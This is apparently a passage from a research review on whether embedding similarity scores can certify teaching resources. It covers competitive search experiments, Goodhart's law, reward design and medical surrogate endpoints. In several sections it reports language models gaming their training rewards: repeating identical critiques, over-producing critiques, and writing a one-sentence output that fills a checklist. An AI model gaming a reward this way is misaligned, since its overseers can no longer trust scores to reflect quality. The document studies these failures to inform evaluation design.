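The competitions closest to alignment review ranked documents by the cosine similarity between their E5 embedding and that of the query. Mordo, Reinman and colleagues (2025) provided data from student competitions of this kind in *Search results diversification in competitive search*. In *White Hat Search Engine Optimization using Large Language Models*, Bardas, Mordo and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o revise the students' documents, then entered GPT-4o in new competitions against students who didn't know about it. They prompted it to aim for first place, stay very close to the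 original document and learn from past rankings. After trying 192 versions of the prompt, they concentrated on two, one with a pair of ranked documents from each of the last three rounds and one with the full rankings from the last two.

They measured success by scaled promotion:

scaled promotion = places gained / most places the document could have gained

A document that rises from fourth to second scores 2/3, or 0.67. A document that falls gets a negative score based on the places it lost. To measure faithfulness, another model checked what share of the sentences in the new version the old version supported. The researchers divided this share by the old version's share when checked against itself, since the checker doesn't accept every sentence even then.

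On the existing student documents, GPT-4o achieved an average promotion of 0.24 with pairs and 0.34 with full rankings. The students' documents in the same rankings averaged −0.11 and −0.13, partly because one document can rise only if others fall. GPT-4o's revisions scored lower on faithfulness, with 0.62 and 0.71 compared with 0.79 for the students.

The gains were much smaller in the live competitions, where students could respond.

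| Average over three rounds | GPT-4o shown pairs | Students competing with it | GPT-4o shown full rankings | Students competing with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaled promotion | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.05 | −0.01 |
| Faithfulness to the previous version | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| Documents of good quality | 82% | 93% | 91% | 73% |
| Relevant documents | 80% | 64% | 80% | 66% |

A document counted as "good quality" if at least three of five annotators considered it valid, as opposed to useless or stuffed with keywords. The competitions covered only 15 queries, and most of the differences were not statistically significant. The quality of the students' documents differed by 20 points between the two sets of competitions although their task was the same, which gives some idea of the noise.

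Even so, GPT-4o wrote to raise an embedding score, and its documents were relevant at least as often as the students'. This is direct evidence that strategic writing need not be harmful. The instruction to stay close to the original probably helped, but a publisher might not follow such a rule.

An earlier program by Goren, Tennenholtz and colleagues (2020), described in *Ranking-Incentivized Quality Preserving Content Modification*, supports the same conclusion. It replaced one sentence in a document with one from a higher-ranked document, chosen to fit the surrounding text. On documents from the 2017 competition, it raised the share that were relevant from 82% to 99%, compared with 80% after the students' own revisions. The program's revisions and the students' were of about the same quality.

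When the program kept revising the same documents in live competitions, they stayed relevant but their quality fell with each round, partly because nothing stopped it from inserting the same sentence twice. Student documents carried over from the 2017 competition improved over the same rounds. Goren and colleagues attribute this improvement to the earlier competition's penalties for low quality, which theirs didn't have. But Raifer and colleagues had suspected that their students were putting in less effort during those rounds, so it isn't clear how much the penalties helped.

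### Ten rounds with three queries per topic

A resource usually has to match several outcomes, so competitions with several queries are more relevant. Nachimovsky, Raiber and colleagues (2024), in *Competitive Retrieval*, had 84 students write documents to rank well for three wordings of the same request. The competitions ran for ten rounds on 30 topics, in four settings. The ranker was either a combination of text features or BERT, a neural network that reads the query and the document together. Students could use generative AI tools in two of the settings.

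At least two of three annotators judged more than 97% of the students' documents relevant, although nobody had told the students to keep them relevant. Where students could use AI tools, at least three of five annotators judged 89% of the documents valid and only 6% stuffed with keywords, compared with 85% and 9% where students couldn't use them. The choice of ranker did not affect quality.

This is the clearest case of content surviving repeated competition, but the conditions were favourable. Every topic started with a relevant example, and improving 150 words takes little more effort than padding them. The 2,520 submissions contained only 847 different texts, so students often resubmitted a document unchanged. Relevance is also an easier test than alignment, since a document can be relevant to a topic while omitting half of what students are meant to learn in a course.

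The choice of ranker affected who won. With the feature-based ranker, about two thirds of the documents that came first for any of the three wordings came first for all three, compared with fewer than 9% with BERT. Coming first for several wordings at once was therefore harder with BERT, but the winner also depended much more on which wording the organisers used.

Nachimovsky, Raiber and colleagues also analysed a simplified game in which authors know the formula and divide their text among m queries. A document scores highest for a query when it devotes a share p of its text to that query. With two authors and at least three queries, the authors can settle on documents that neither wants to change only if

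p ≤ 1 / (m − 1)

For three queries, the limit is one half. If the ranker favours documents that devote 60% of their text to a query, one of the two authors can always gain by rewriting, so the revisions may never end. A stable outcome always exists when there are at least as many authors as queries. Even when one exists, authors who keep responding to each other may not reach it.

### Whether the documents became more alike

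As in 2017, losing documents became more similar to the winners. Students shared 44 of the prompts they had given to AI tools, and 24 included a winning document from the previous round. Yet documents written with AI tools resembled the previous round's documents less than documents written without AI tools did.

Mordo, Kordonsky and colleagues (2025), in *CSP*, simulated 30-round competitions between language models and found that the models reduced the diversity of documents more than students had. The choice of language model affected the course of a competition more than the choice of ranker did. All the players in a simulated competition used the same model, with personas such as an English teacher or a professional editor to vary their writing. The students could choose their own tools and prompts, which may explain why their documents stayed more varied.

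A loss of diversity would be easy to miss in alignment review, because each resource might pass on its own even if a school's options had shrunk to several versions of the same lesson.

### Writers and rankers of the same kind

A writer's tools may suit some rankers better than others. In *A Multi-Agent Perspective on Modern Information Retrieval*, Nachimovsky, Tennenholtz and Kurland (2025) had five programs revise documents from earlier student competitions, then ranked the results with different rankers. Three programs replaced a sentence, choosing the new one by shared words or embedding similarity. The other two, the small language models Gemma and Llama, rewrote the text. The table gives the average scaled promotion under five of the rankers, including BM25, which counts shared words.

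| Reviser | BM25 | Contriever | E5 | Gemma | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 0.07 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Sentence chosen by shared words | 0.43 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Sentence chosen with Contriever | 0.27 | 0.36 | 0.29 | 0.23 | 0.09 |
| Sentence chosen with E5 | 0.23 | 0.31 | 0.33 | 0.18 | 0.09 |
| Gemma | 0.22 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.50 | 0.28 |
| Llama | 0.08 | 0.27 | 0.24 | 0.35 | 0.64 |

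Under every ranker, the program that matched it gained the most. That advantage was modest when the ranker was an embedding model. Under E5, promotion was 0.33 for the matching program and 0.24 even for the one that only looked at shared words. Under Llama, promotion ranged from 0.05 to 0.64. A school that replaced its similarity score with an LLM judge might therefore give a large advantage to publishers who wrote with the same model. The researchers tuned each program's settings to the ranker, so an author without that feedback would probably gain less.

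These gains may also shrink when every writer is revising. In another simulation, four programs competed for four rounds against a document that never changed. The unchanged document's average rank was between 2.8 and 3.5 out of five, depending on the set-up, which is close to the middle. All five documents had already been through ten rounds of competition, so there may have been few easy improvements left.

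### What a published ranking reveals

GPT-4o needed only two or three past rankings to improve its position. With many more, an author can train a model. *RLRF* (Mordo, Dekel and colleagues, 2025) simulated competitions on 450 queries for 30 rounds each, producing 13,500 rankings under E5, and then trained a small Mistral model to favour the kind of text that had ranked first over the kind that had ranked last. The model had no access to scores or to the ranker's internal workings.

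On new queries, the trained model won 60% of rounds against four untrained language models, the best of which won 11%. Five equally good players would each have won 20%. A version trained on ranked variants of a document, without simulated competition, won only 29%. Much of the benefit therefore came from learning how to respond to rivals.

The training partly carried over to other rankers. A model trained on Contriever's rankings won 50% of rounds under E5 and 58% under BM25. A model trained on E5's rankings won 28% of rounds under Contriever, not significantly more than its strongest rival.

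The trained model's documents were more relevant than its rivals' in the first round and usually stayed more faithful to the original. By round 30, the rivals had largely caught up in relevance as everyone converged on similar, highly relevant texts. Imitation improved the content here because the top-ranked documents were good.

Keeping the scoring model secret therefore protects a school only partly. Secrecy makes optimised text much harder to produce, because doing so usually requires the model's weights. But authors can still copy the resources at the top of a published list or test their wording on another embedding model. In the 2025 comparison, sentences chosen with Contriever produced nearly 90% as much promotion under E5 as sentences chosen with E5 itself.

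Authors can draw the wrong conclusion from a ranking, as the students who dropped the query's words did, but each new ranking helps them correct their mistakes. A school that publishes one list a year gives them few chances to do so and little data for training a model. If a platform updates its ranking after every upload, a publisher could collect thousands of rankings by submitting small variations of the same lesson.

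## Language models selected or trained on a similarity score

A platform can end up with a high-scoring lesson that nobody wrote to score well. It might use a language model to generate ten lessons on a topic and keep the one with the highest similarity score, or train the model to write higher-scoring lessons. Both methods favour anything that raises the score, whether or not it helps anyone learn.

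### Keeping the best of ten

Suppose, as in regressional Goodhart, that a lesson's score S is the sum of its true alignment V and an error e:

S = V + e

V and e are independent, and each follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If experts could see V directly and picked the best of ten lessons, its V would average 1.54. If a program instead picks the lesson with the highest S, its V averages only 1.09. S has a standard deviation of √2, so the highest of ten scores averages 1.54 × √2, or 2.18, and V accounts for half of that on average because V and e vary equally.

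More generally, if the error has standard deviation σ and the best of n draws from a standard bell curve averages mₙ, then

expected V of the winner = mₙ / √(1 + σ²)

| Lessons generated | Picked by V | Picked by S, σ = 1 | Picked by S, σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.09 | 0.69 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.77 | 1.12 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 2.29 | 1.45 |

With ten lessons, doubling the error's standard deviation lowers the winner's expected V from 1.09 to 0.69 but raises its average score from 2.18 to 3.44, so a platform that looked only at its winners' scores would prefer the noisier measure.

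Selection still helps in every row, because a higher score always means a higher expected V when both V and e follow bell curves. The middle case, σ = 1, may be fairly realistic. If experts accept the better half of the lessons, a score with this much error ranks the accepted lesson higher in 83% of pairs containing one accepted and one rejected lesson. Voyage reached the same accuracy on the 264 generated texts in the 2025 study, of which experts accepted 47%. The comparison is rough, since nobody knows whether the errors in that study followed a bell curve, but it suggests that keeping the highest-scoring of ten ordinary generated lessons would be worthwhile.

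The score is less useful for choosing among the top-scoring lessons. With σ = 1, its correlation with V is 0.71 over all lessons, 0.38 among the top tenth by score and 0.30 among the top hundredth. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that, for normal distributions, this correlation falls towards zero extremely slowly as selection becomes stricter. They call this a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which further selection becomes useless but does no harm.

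### Rare errors that are very large

The result depends heavily on how often extreme errors occur. If errors follow a bell curve, extreme ones almost never occur, and an error above four standard deviations is about 700 times rarer than one above two. In a heavy-tailed distribution, errors become rarer much more slowly as they get larger. Under a power law, for example, an error twice as large might be only six times rarer, whatever the starting size.

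Suppose σ = 1 as before, but one generated lesson in a hundred has a fluke that adds 10 to its score and nothing to its alignment, perhaps because the model got stuck repeating the list of outcomes.

| Lessons generated | Expected V without flukes | Expected V with flukes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.09 | 0.99 |
| 100 | 1.77 | 0.77 |
| 1,000 | 2.29 | about 1.06 |

The top-scoring lesson from a batch of 100 is now worse than the top-scoring lesson from a batch of ten, because a batch of 100 has a 63% chance of containing a fluke, and a fluke always scores highest. A batch of 1,000 contains about ten flukes, and the program picks the best-scoring one, so some of the benefit returns.

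If the flukes could be of any size, the benefit might never return. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies what happens when a program accepts only texts with S above a threshold and keeps raising the threshold. If the error is independent of V and its tail is sufficiently heavier than V's, the expected V of the accepted texts falls back to the average for all texts, the same as with no selection. If the error's tail is light enough and V has no upper limit, the expected V grows without limit. The results differ because, when the sum of a heavy-tailed quantity and a lighter-tailed one is very large, the heavy-tailed one usually accounts for nearly all of it.

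The negative correlation between score and quality that El-Mhamdi and Hoang found among top scores can arise as follows. In their model, quality runs from 0 to 1 and the error follows a power law. If the threshold is 4 and the power law's density falls as x to the power of −3.5, a text of quality 1 needs an error of at least 3 to pass, and a text of quality 0 needs at least 4. Errors above a given minimum exceed it by two thirds of that minimum on average. The passing texts of quality 1 therefore score 4 + 2 = 6 on average and those of quality 0 score 4 + 2.67 = 6.67, so the worse texts that pass tend to score higher.

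They suggest that with errors like these, even a correlation of 0.9 between score and quality may not justify keeping fewer than about the top 49%. To keep only the top 1% safely, the correlation would have to be about 0.99995.

Cosine similarity can't exceed 1, so its error can't be heavy-tailed in the strict sense, and Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded score prevents the catastrophic case. But the flukes in the table were bounded too. If ordinary lessons all score between 0.85 and 0.90, a near copy of the outcome statement that scores 0.98 is still an enormous outlier.

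The assumption that errors are independent of quality is also doubtful. Thin lessons have more room to restate their outcomes, so large errors may be more common among bad lessons. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct an example in which the error averages zero at every level of quality but has heavier tails for worse options. Selecting for the highest scores can then make the expected quality arbitrarily bad.

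Kwa and colleagues had a chat model generate 16,000 short texts and scored them with a reward model, a program trained to predict which answers people prefer. The scores roughly followed a bell curve, which suggests that the reward model's errors are light-tailed but doesn't prove it. The test didn't cover similarity scores, but a platform could run the same check on its own similarity score with a few thousand generated lessons. It would learn more if experts also read the highest-scoring lessons.

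### Why training can help at first and then do harm

Training goes further than selection because it changes what the model writes. In reinforcement learning, the model typically writes several texts for a prompt, and a program gives each one a score, called a reward. Training then makes texts like the high-scoring ones more likely. After thousands of repetitions, the model may write texts that it would rarely have produced before training.

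In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) trained programs on a proxy reward in small simulated problems, such as finding a path through a grid, and tracked the true reward. In 19.3% of the experiments, the true reward rose at first and later fell as training optimized the proxy more strongly.

They explain this geometrically. The possible behaviours form a solid with flat faces, and training moves through it in the direction that raises the proxy fastest. When training reaches a face, it has to continue along that face, and the new direction may lower the true reward.

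The same thing can happen to a lesson with a page limit. Let x be the share of the page used for explanation and y the share used for restating the outcomes, so x + y can't exceed 1. Suppose alignment is x, but the score is x + 2y.

| Stage | Explanation (x) | Restatement (y) | Alignment | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blank page | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Page just full | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 1.67 |
| End of training | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

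While there is room on the page, the fastest way to raise the similarity score is to add both restatement of the outcome and explanation, so alignment improves. Restatement counts twice as much as explanation toward the score, so once the page is full, the score can rise only if restatement replaces explanation. If restatement counted half as much as explanation, explanation would replace restatement and alignment would keep rising.

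Karwowski and colleagues propose a rule for stopping training early that provably avoids the drop. In practice, a platform can't see true alignment during training, and the score rises even as alignment falls, so experts would need to review samples along the way.

### BERTScore and its early use as a reward

Researchers have used embedding similarity as a training reward since at least 2019, often in the form of BERTScore. Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019), in *BERTScore*, designed it to compare a generated sentence with one written by a person. It keeps the token vectors from the language model BERT separate instead of pooling them, and matches each token with the most similar token in the other text:

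recall = average, over the reference's tokens, of the highest cosine with any candidate token

precision = average, over the candidate's tokens, of the highest cosine with any reference token

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

An older measure, BLEU, counts the word sequences two sentences share. Given the reference "people like foreign cars", it gives a higher score to "people like visiting places abroad" than to "consumers prefer imported cars". BERTScore can match "imported" with "foreign", and it agreed with human ratings of machine translations better than BLEU and other existing measures did.

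The score's recall and precision resemble two of the checks in alignment review. Recall falls if the candidate leaves something out, and precision falls if it adds unrelated words, whereas a single cosine similarity does not distinguish the two. However, the score lets several candidate tokens match the same reference token, so it does not directly penalise repetition.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning with Distributional Semantic Rewards for Abstractive Summarization* (Li, Lei and colleagues, 2019) used BERTScore as the reward for training a model to summarise news articles. The comparison model combined ordinary training on reference summaries with a reward based on ROUGE, a measure of shared wording. Crowd workers compared 500 pairs of summaries from each of two datasets. They judged the BERTScore model's summary more relevant in 45% of pairs and less relevant in 27% on one dataset, and 49%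 and 39% on the other. They also judged its summaries more fluent.

The model trained with the BERTScore reward repeated itself less than might be expected from the formula. On the longer summaries, 22% of its five-word sequences were repeats, compared with 67% for the comparison model. Because BERT's vectors depend on context, a repeated word may match the reference less well the second time. However, the model made some odd substitutions, such as "wins victory" for "takes victory".

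Schmidt and Hofmann (2020), in *BERT as a Teacher*, built a related reward for text generated without a prompt. They also had to reward variety, because otherwise the model would have kept producing a single high-scoring output. A platform that trained a model on similarity to one accepted lesson might likewise get many nearly identical lessons.

### Higher BERTScore, less content

In *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (September 2026), Zhao, He and colleagues compared BERTScore directly with rewards based on content. They wanted to put into words what a language model represents internally after reading a short text, so they trained a second model to reconstruct the text from the first model's internal numbers alone.

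To improve the reconstructions, they sampled eight for each text, paired a high-scoring one with a low-scoring one, and trained the model to prefer the high-scoring one. In one version, the score was BERTScore against the original text. In two others, a separate model read only the reconstruction and answered a question about the text's gist or a detail, and a judge model graded the answer against the original. The table shows the results on 1,560 new texts.

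| Preference training on | BERTScore F1 | Gist questions | Detail questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.424 | 0.254 | 0.335 |
| BERTScore | 0.423 | 0.247 | 0.332 |
| Gist questions | 0.348 | 0.363 | 0.422 |
| Detail questions | 0.364 | 0.324 | 0.405 |

Training on BERTScore left BERTScore almost unchanged and slightly lowered both measures of content. Those losses are too small to mean much, since the gains from the study's main reward varied by about 0.01 between training runs. Training on questions clearly improved the content but lowered BERTScore. Anyone choosing among these four models by BERTScore would have rejected the two that preserved the most information.

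The question-based rewards had an advantage, because the evaluation used the same kind of question and the same judge model. But training on gist questions improved the answers to detail questions and vice versa, so the gains went beyond the measure used in training. BERTScore was a poor guide to which reconstruction contained more of the original, but the model wasn't exploiting it, since the score never rose.

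The questions were also imperfect rewards. Training on gist questions reduced the overlap in names and numbers between the reconstruction and the original, so Zhao and colleagues added a reward for matching them and repeated the training for several rounds. With one model, the share of highly repetitive outputs rose from 0.6% to 28% after four rounds, even as its answers to the questions improved. On summaries of patients' notes, the share of reconstructions that gave the patient's correct sex fell from 96% to 70%, the same share the answering model got right with no text.

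### Models that exploited their reward

In other cases, the reward rose while the texts got worse. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes a model trained to write critiques like those people write. The researchers first rewarded recall, or how much of the human critique the model's critique covered. The model began writing too many critiques, and its reward rose while its performance on benchmarks fell.

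The researchers then used F1, which also takes account of precision, the share of the model's points that match the human critique. After a long period of training, the model began repeating identical critiques. Repetition could raise the score. If two of a critique's four points match, its precision is 50%, but repeating one of the matching points four more times makes it six out of eight, or 75%. The researchers responded by adding an instruction to check for repetition first. A prompted language model judged the similarity here, so the result doesn't show that an embedding score would fail in the same way. Both failures have counterparts in teaching resources, though, since a lesson can mention every conceivable topic or restate one outcome repeatedly.

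A checklist can fail as well. In *ACTG-ARL*, Hu, McKenna and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write biology abstracts that fit a list of eight attributes, such as the research area, the organism and the goal of the study. Another model identified the attributes from each abstract, and the reward was the share it got right. One output scored eight out of eight with a single sentence about memory and nerve connections in fruit fly larvae. It was not a proper abstract because it reported no methods or findings, which the checklist did not require.

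The reward in that study was based on a rubric and used no embeddings. An embedding-based measure, MAUVE, helped reveal the problem. It compares a collection of generated texts with a collection of real ones, and the score dropped sharply as the model learned to write short summaries. A comparison with complete, real examples can catch a missing part that nobody thought to put in the rubric.

To fix the problem, Hu and colleagues had the original model write several abstracts for each list of attributes and kept the one that fit best. They then trained the model to imitate these abstracts while also training it on the reward. The new model followed the attributes about as well as the one that had exploited the reward, and its abstracts resembled real ones. Selection worked here because the original model rarely wrote anything very different from a normal abstract, so even its highest-scoring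 outputs usually read like normal abstracts.

### Similarity as one reward among several

The most encouraging result for similarity rewards comes from teaching material. Pappone, Lazzaroni and colleagues (2025), in *Shaping Explanations*, trained a model to explain the answers to questions from Italian medical school entrance exams. The main reward compared the embedding of the model's explanation with that of one written by a tutor:

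reward = 4 × (cosine with the tutor's explanation − cosine with an average explanation)

They subtracted the second cosine because explanations are generally similar to each other. The subtraction probably also discouraged generic text. An explanation with a cosine of 0.85 to both gets no reward, while a more specific one with 0.90 and 0.75 gets a reward of 0.60. The model received separate rewards for choosing the right answer, using the required format and writing out its reasoning.

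Three language models then compared explanations from differently trained versions, with no labels showing which version had produced each one. The researchers summarised the results as Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players.

| Main reward for the explanation | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| Embedding similarity | 1554 |
| Embedding similarity and ROUGE | 1542 |
| ROUGE | 1507 |
| Rating by an LLM judge | 1481 |
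| None (baseline model) | 1467 |

On the usual Elo scale, the top model would win about 62% of comparisons with the baseline and 57% of those with the model trained on ROUGE. In a related comparison, it answered 58.1% of reasoning questions correctly, almost the same as the 58.0% for the models trained on ROUGE or an LLM judge, so the benefit was in the explanations.

Several features of this set-up probably helped. The reference was a full explanation of the same question rather than a one-line outcome. The model lost a full point for a wrong answer, regardless of its explanation. Training was fairly short, at 1,000 steps, and included a penalty for moving too far from the original model. No people rated the explanations, and Pappone and colleagues acknowledge that a model could still game the reward.

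Results may be sensitive to the balance between rewards. In *Reward-Decomposed Reinforcement Learning for Immersive Video Role-Playing*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained a model to speak as a film character after watching a clip. BERTScore against a reference line was one of four rewards. The others covered the output's format, how well its description fitted the video, and whether its reasoning made the reference line easier to predict. With the best weights, the model averaged 73.1 out of 100 on three measures of quality, compared with 69.8 before reinforcement learning. When the researchers gave all four rewards a weight of 1.0 and then raised BERTScore's to 1.2, every measure fell and the average dropped to 70.3.

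Wang and colleagues think the extra weight pushed the model towards surface matching. That is plausible, but their main results come from single training runs, so such a large drop from such a small change could also be partly chance. They removed two of the other rewards, one at a time, to test their contributions, but never removed BERTScore, so the model might have done just as well without it.

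## What the cases share, where they differ and which safeguards help

In each case so far, someone wanted to judge a property that takes time to check, such as knowledge, relevance or fit with a standard, and used wording as a quicker sign of it. The cases differ mainly in whether authors could see the text their writing had to match and in what they could gain by matching it.

| Case | Property to certify | Text to match | Can authors see it? | What authors gain | What researchers measured |
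|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teaching videos and generated lessons | Coverage of all outcomes, without errors or unrelated matter | An accepted video | No | Nothing | Order of accepted and rejected resources; learners' answers |
| Common Core textbooks | Fit with the standards | The standards (no similarity score) | Yes | Sales | Content by topic and demand; reviewers' verdicts |
| Student essays | Knowledge and writing | Marked essays or a source text | Source texts only | Marks | Agreement with human marks; scores of altered essays |
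| Search passages | An answer to the query | The query | Yes, in most tests | Visibility | Rank of passages without the answer |
| Conference abstracts | The reviewer's expertise | The reviewer's past papers | Yes | A friendly reviewer | The reviewer's rank before and after rewording |
| Résumés | Fitness for the job | The job advertisement | Yes | An interview | Rank after adding the advertisement's words |
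| Writing competitions | Relevance and quality | The query | Yes, with past rankings | Exam credit | Rank, relevance and quality over several rounds |
| Language model training | Quality of the text | A human-written text or a checklist | Only through the reward | A higher reward | Scores and quality after training |

None of the cases has everything that matters for alignment review. The teaching study had expert labels, but no one writing the texts had a reason to raise the similarity score. The textbook studies involved publishers with money at stake, but they didn't use a similarity score.

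### When the score stops tracking alignment

An author who has an hour to spend on a resource and cares only about its similarity score will reword it whenever that would raise the score more than improving the teaching would. Rewording often does raise the score more, and it probably did for the reworded conference abstracts. This is less likely when substantive content is quick to write, as in the 150-word competition documents, which mostly stayed relevant.

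Rewording also depends on knowing what to match, and the students who imitated a planted winner got this wrong. Courses publish their outcomes, so people writing teaching resources would rarely have to guess. When the target is secret, feedback can be used instead, as when a small Mistral model learned to win from past rankings.

Finally, the score has to determine something the author cares about, though the stakes can be small. School pupils tailored their writing to a similarity score that was used only for practice feedback.

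When all these conditions hold, misleading scores are likely, and a validation study would catch them only if its sample included strategic text. Similarly, tests with ordinary search questions did not reveal that retrievers ranked foils above answers.

There is some direct evidence that a measure can lose validity after it becomes a target. *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation* (Schuff, Adel and colleagues, 2022) examined a public leaderboard for systems that answer questions and select the sentences that support each answer. Seventy-five people rated the output of ten submitted systems and five artificial ones. Across successive 12-month windows, the correlation between the leaderboard's main score and the ratings fell from moderately positive to weak and in some cases negative. Each window contained few of the ten real systems, so the decline could partly be chance. It is still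 what one would expect if developers had found ways to raise the score that did not help users.

### The effect on a pass mark

A hypothetical platform receives 1,000 resources, half of them aligned. Its similarity score passes 80% of the aligned resources and 20% of the misaligned ones. Some authors then reword their misaligned resources, and those resources now pass as often as aligned ones.

| Misaligned resources reworded | Aligned resources passed | Misaligned resources passed | Share of passes that are aligned |
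|---|---|---|---|
| None | 400 | 100 | 80% |
| Half | 400 | 250 | 62% |
| All | 400 | 400 | 50% |

If authors reword a share r of the misaligned resources, the share of passes that are aligned is

0.8 / (1 + 0.6r)

In the last row, half of the resources that pass are aligned, but so were half of all submissions, so a resource that passes is no more likely to be aligned than one picked at random. A stricter pass mark would not help if reworded resources score the same as aligned ones.

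Repeating the validation study on the original sample would not reveal the decline, because those resources still have their old wording and would again pass at rates of 80% and 20%. The platform could notice that total passes had risen from 500 to 650 or 800, but better lessons would also raise the total, so someone has to read the new resources to tell whether the lessons improved.

The share of misaligned resources among those that pass also depends on how many submissions are aligned to begin with. If only one in five is aligned, as might happen when authors generate lessons in bulk, half of the resources that pass are misaligned before any rewording. That share rises to 80% once all the misaligned resources have been reworded.

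### Surrogate endpoints in medicine

Medical statisticians have studied a similar problem for decades. A trial that measures how long patients live can take many years, so researchers often measure a surrogate endpoint instead, such as whether a tumour has grown. They need to know whether a treatment that improves the surrogate also helps the patient.

In 1989 the biostatistician Ross Prentice proposed formal criteria for a valid surrogate. The surrogate has to predict the true outcome, and it has to capture the whole effect of the treatment. As *Informed decision‐making* sets out, the second requirement means that once the surrogate is known, the treatment gives no further information about the patient's risk:

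risk given surrogate and treatment = risk given surrogate

If rewording is the treatment and passing is the surrogate, the pass-rate example breaks this rule, because the chance that a passing resource is aligned depends on whether it was reworded. When authors reword half of the misaligned resources, 200 reworded resources pass and none of them is aligned. Of the 450 resources that pass without rewording, 400 (89%) are aligned.

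Few surrogates fully meet Prentice's standard, and *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* calls it very high and probably unrealistic. But ignoring it can be dangerous. After a heart attack, patients with certain irregular heartbeats are more likely to die, so doctors expected drugs that suppressed these heartbeats to save lives. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested this on 1,498 patients. According to *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, the researchers stopped the trial early because patients on two of the drugs died at 2.5 times the rate of those on a placebo.

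*Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* (Shafie Khorassani, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) uses such drugs to illustrate the surrogate paradox, in which a treatment improves a surrogate associated with better outcomes but makes the outcome itself worse. This can happen because the treatment harms the outcome directly, without acting through the surrogate, or because a confounder affects both the surrogate and the outcome. For outcome statements, the confounder could be the author's care, and a template that inserts the statements does not add that care.

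*Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016) points out that even a perfect correlation between a measure and its target does not ensure that raising the measure will raise the target. Suppose every author states an outcome exactly once for each lesson that teaches it. The number of statements then predicts the number of lessons perfectly. If a publisher cuts a lesson to make room for two more statements, the predicted number of lessons rises while the actual number falls.

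### Differences between resources and changes to a resource

Statisticians therefore validate surrogates at two levels. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* (Buyse, Saad and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes the two questions involved. The first is whether the surrogate predicts outcomes among patients, and the second is whether a treatment's effect on the surrogate predicts its effect on the outcome. Researchers can answer the first with a study of patients, but they need several randomised trials to answer the second.

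A surrogate can predict outcomes well for individual patients but poorly for comparisons between treatments. Some patients with breast cancer receive drugs before surgery, and sometimes no tumour remains by the time of the operation. In 12 trials with 11,955 patients, those with no remaining tumour had less than half the rate of later relapse or death (a hazard ratio of 0.44). Yet differences between treatments in how often they eliminated the tumour explained only 3% of the differences in their effects on relapse and death. A surrogate can also predict well in both respects. For survival without a relapse after surgery for one type of breast cancer, the corresponding figure was 85%.

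A surrogate can also stop being valid over time. In advanced bowel cancer, treatment effects on the time before the disease progressed once explained 98% of the differences in effects on survival, but only 46% in a later analysis of more trials. Buyse and colleagues suggest that better treatments after progression may weaken such relationships, so an old validation can stop applying even if nobody games the measure.

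The 79% accuracy that Molavi Hajiagha and colleagues report is the patient-level kind of evidence, because it comes from comparing different resources as their authors wrote them. To validate the score at the other level, researchers would have to revise resources in several ways and check whether the revisions that raise the score most also improve alignment most.

A few results from language models are similar to this, but they conflict. Training a model on similarity to a tutor's explanations produced explanations that other models preferred. But training a model to preserve more of a text's content lowered its BERTScore, so the score moved in the wrong direction for the best changes.

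### From score to expert verdict to learning

For a school, the expert's verdict is itself a surrogate for learning. Two positive correlations in a chain don't guarantee a positive correlation between its ends. If the score correlates at a with the verdict and the verdict at b with learning, the correlation between score and learning can lie anywhere between

ab − √((1 − a²)(1 − b²)) and ab + √((1 − a²)(1 − b²))

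With a = 0.6 and b = 0.3, the correlation between the score and learning can be anywhere from −0.58 to 0.94. If the score is related to learning only through the properties that the verdict captures, the correlation is ab, or 0.18. It has to be positive only when a² + b² is greater than 1.

The learner experiment in the 2025 study avoided this uncertainty by testing the score directly against learning, and the result was positive. But it compared the top three texts on each topic as the language models wrote them, so it can't show whether raising a text's score would help anyone learn.

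Teachers who fill the gaps in a textbook weaken the second link, between alignment and learning. Doctors can weaken the link between a surrogate and survival in the same way. If they give stronger drugs to patients whose tumours remain, a worse first treatment may lead to the same survival. Buyse and colleagues regard treatment changes in response to the surrogate as arguably the most important reason that surrogates fail. A school with inexperienced teachers, or with learners who study alone, has less protection against gaps in its textbooks.

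### When a published criterion improves the work

Strategic classification is a branch of machine learning and economics that studies how people respond when a program evaluates them. Early models treated every response as manipulation. *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (2019) distinguishes gaming, which changes the program's result but not the property being measured, from improvement, which changes both. A system designed to resist all changes can also reject people who have really improved.

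*How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2018) shows when a published rule can lead people to improve. In its main example, a student can study, cheat on a test or copy homework answers from the internet. Suppose an hour of cheating adds 3 points to the test score, an hour of copying adds 3 points to the homework score, and an hour of studying adds 2 points to each.

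If only the test counts, cheating raises the student's grade fastest. If the test and the homework each count for half, an hour of studying adds 2 points to the grade, while an hour of cheating or copying adds only 1.5. Cheating and copying each raise one score faster than studying does, but only studying raises both, so it is the best choice as long as the test counts for between one third and two thirds of the grade.

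More generally, a teacher can find suitable weights only if

(studying's effect on the test / cheating's effect) + (studying's effect on homework / copying's effect) ≥ 1

Here the sum is 2/3 + 2/3, or 4/3. If studying added only 1 point to each score, the sum would be 2/3 and no weighting would make studying worthwhile. Adding more checks could help if each needed its own trick. With four equally weighted checks, an hour of studying would add 1 point to the grade, compared with 0.75 for an hour of any one trick.

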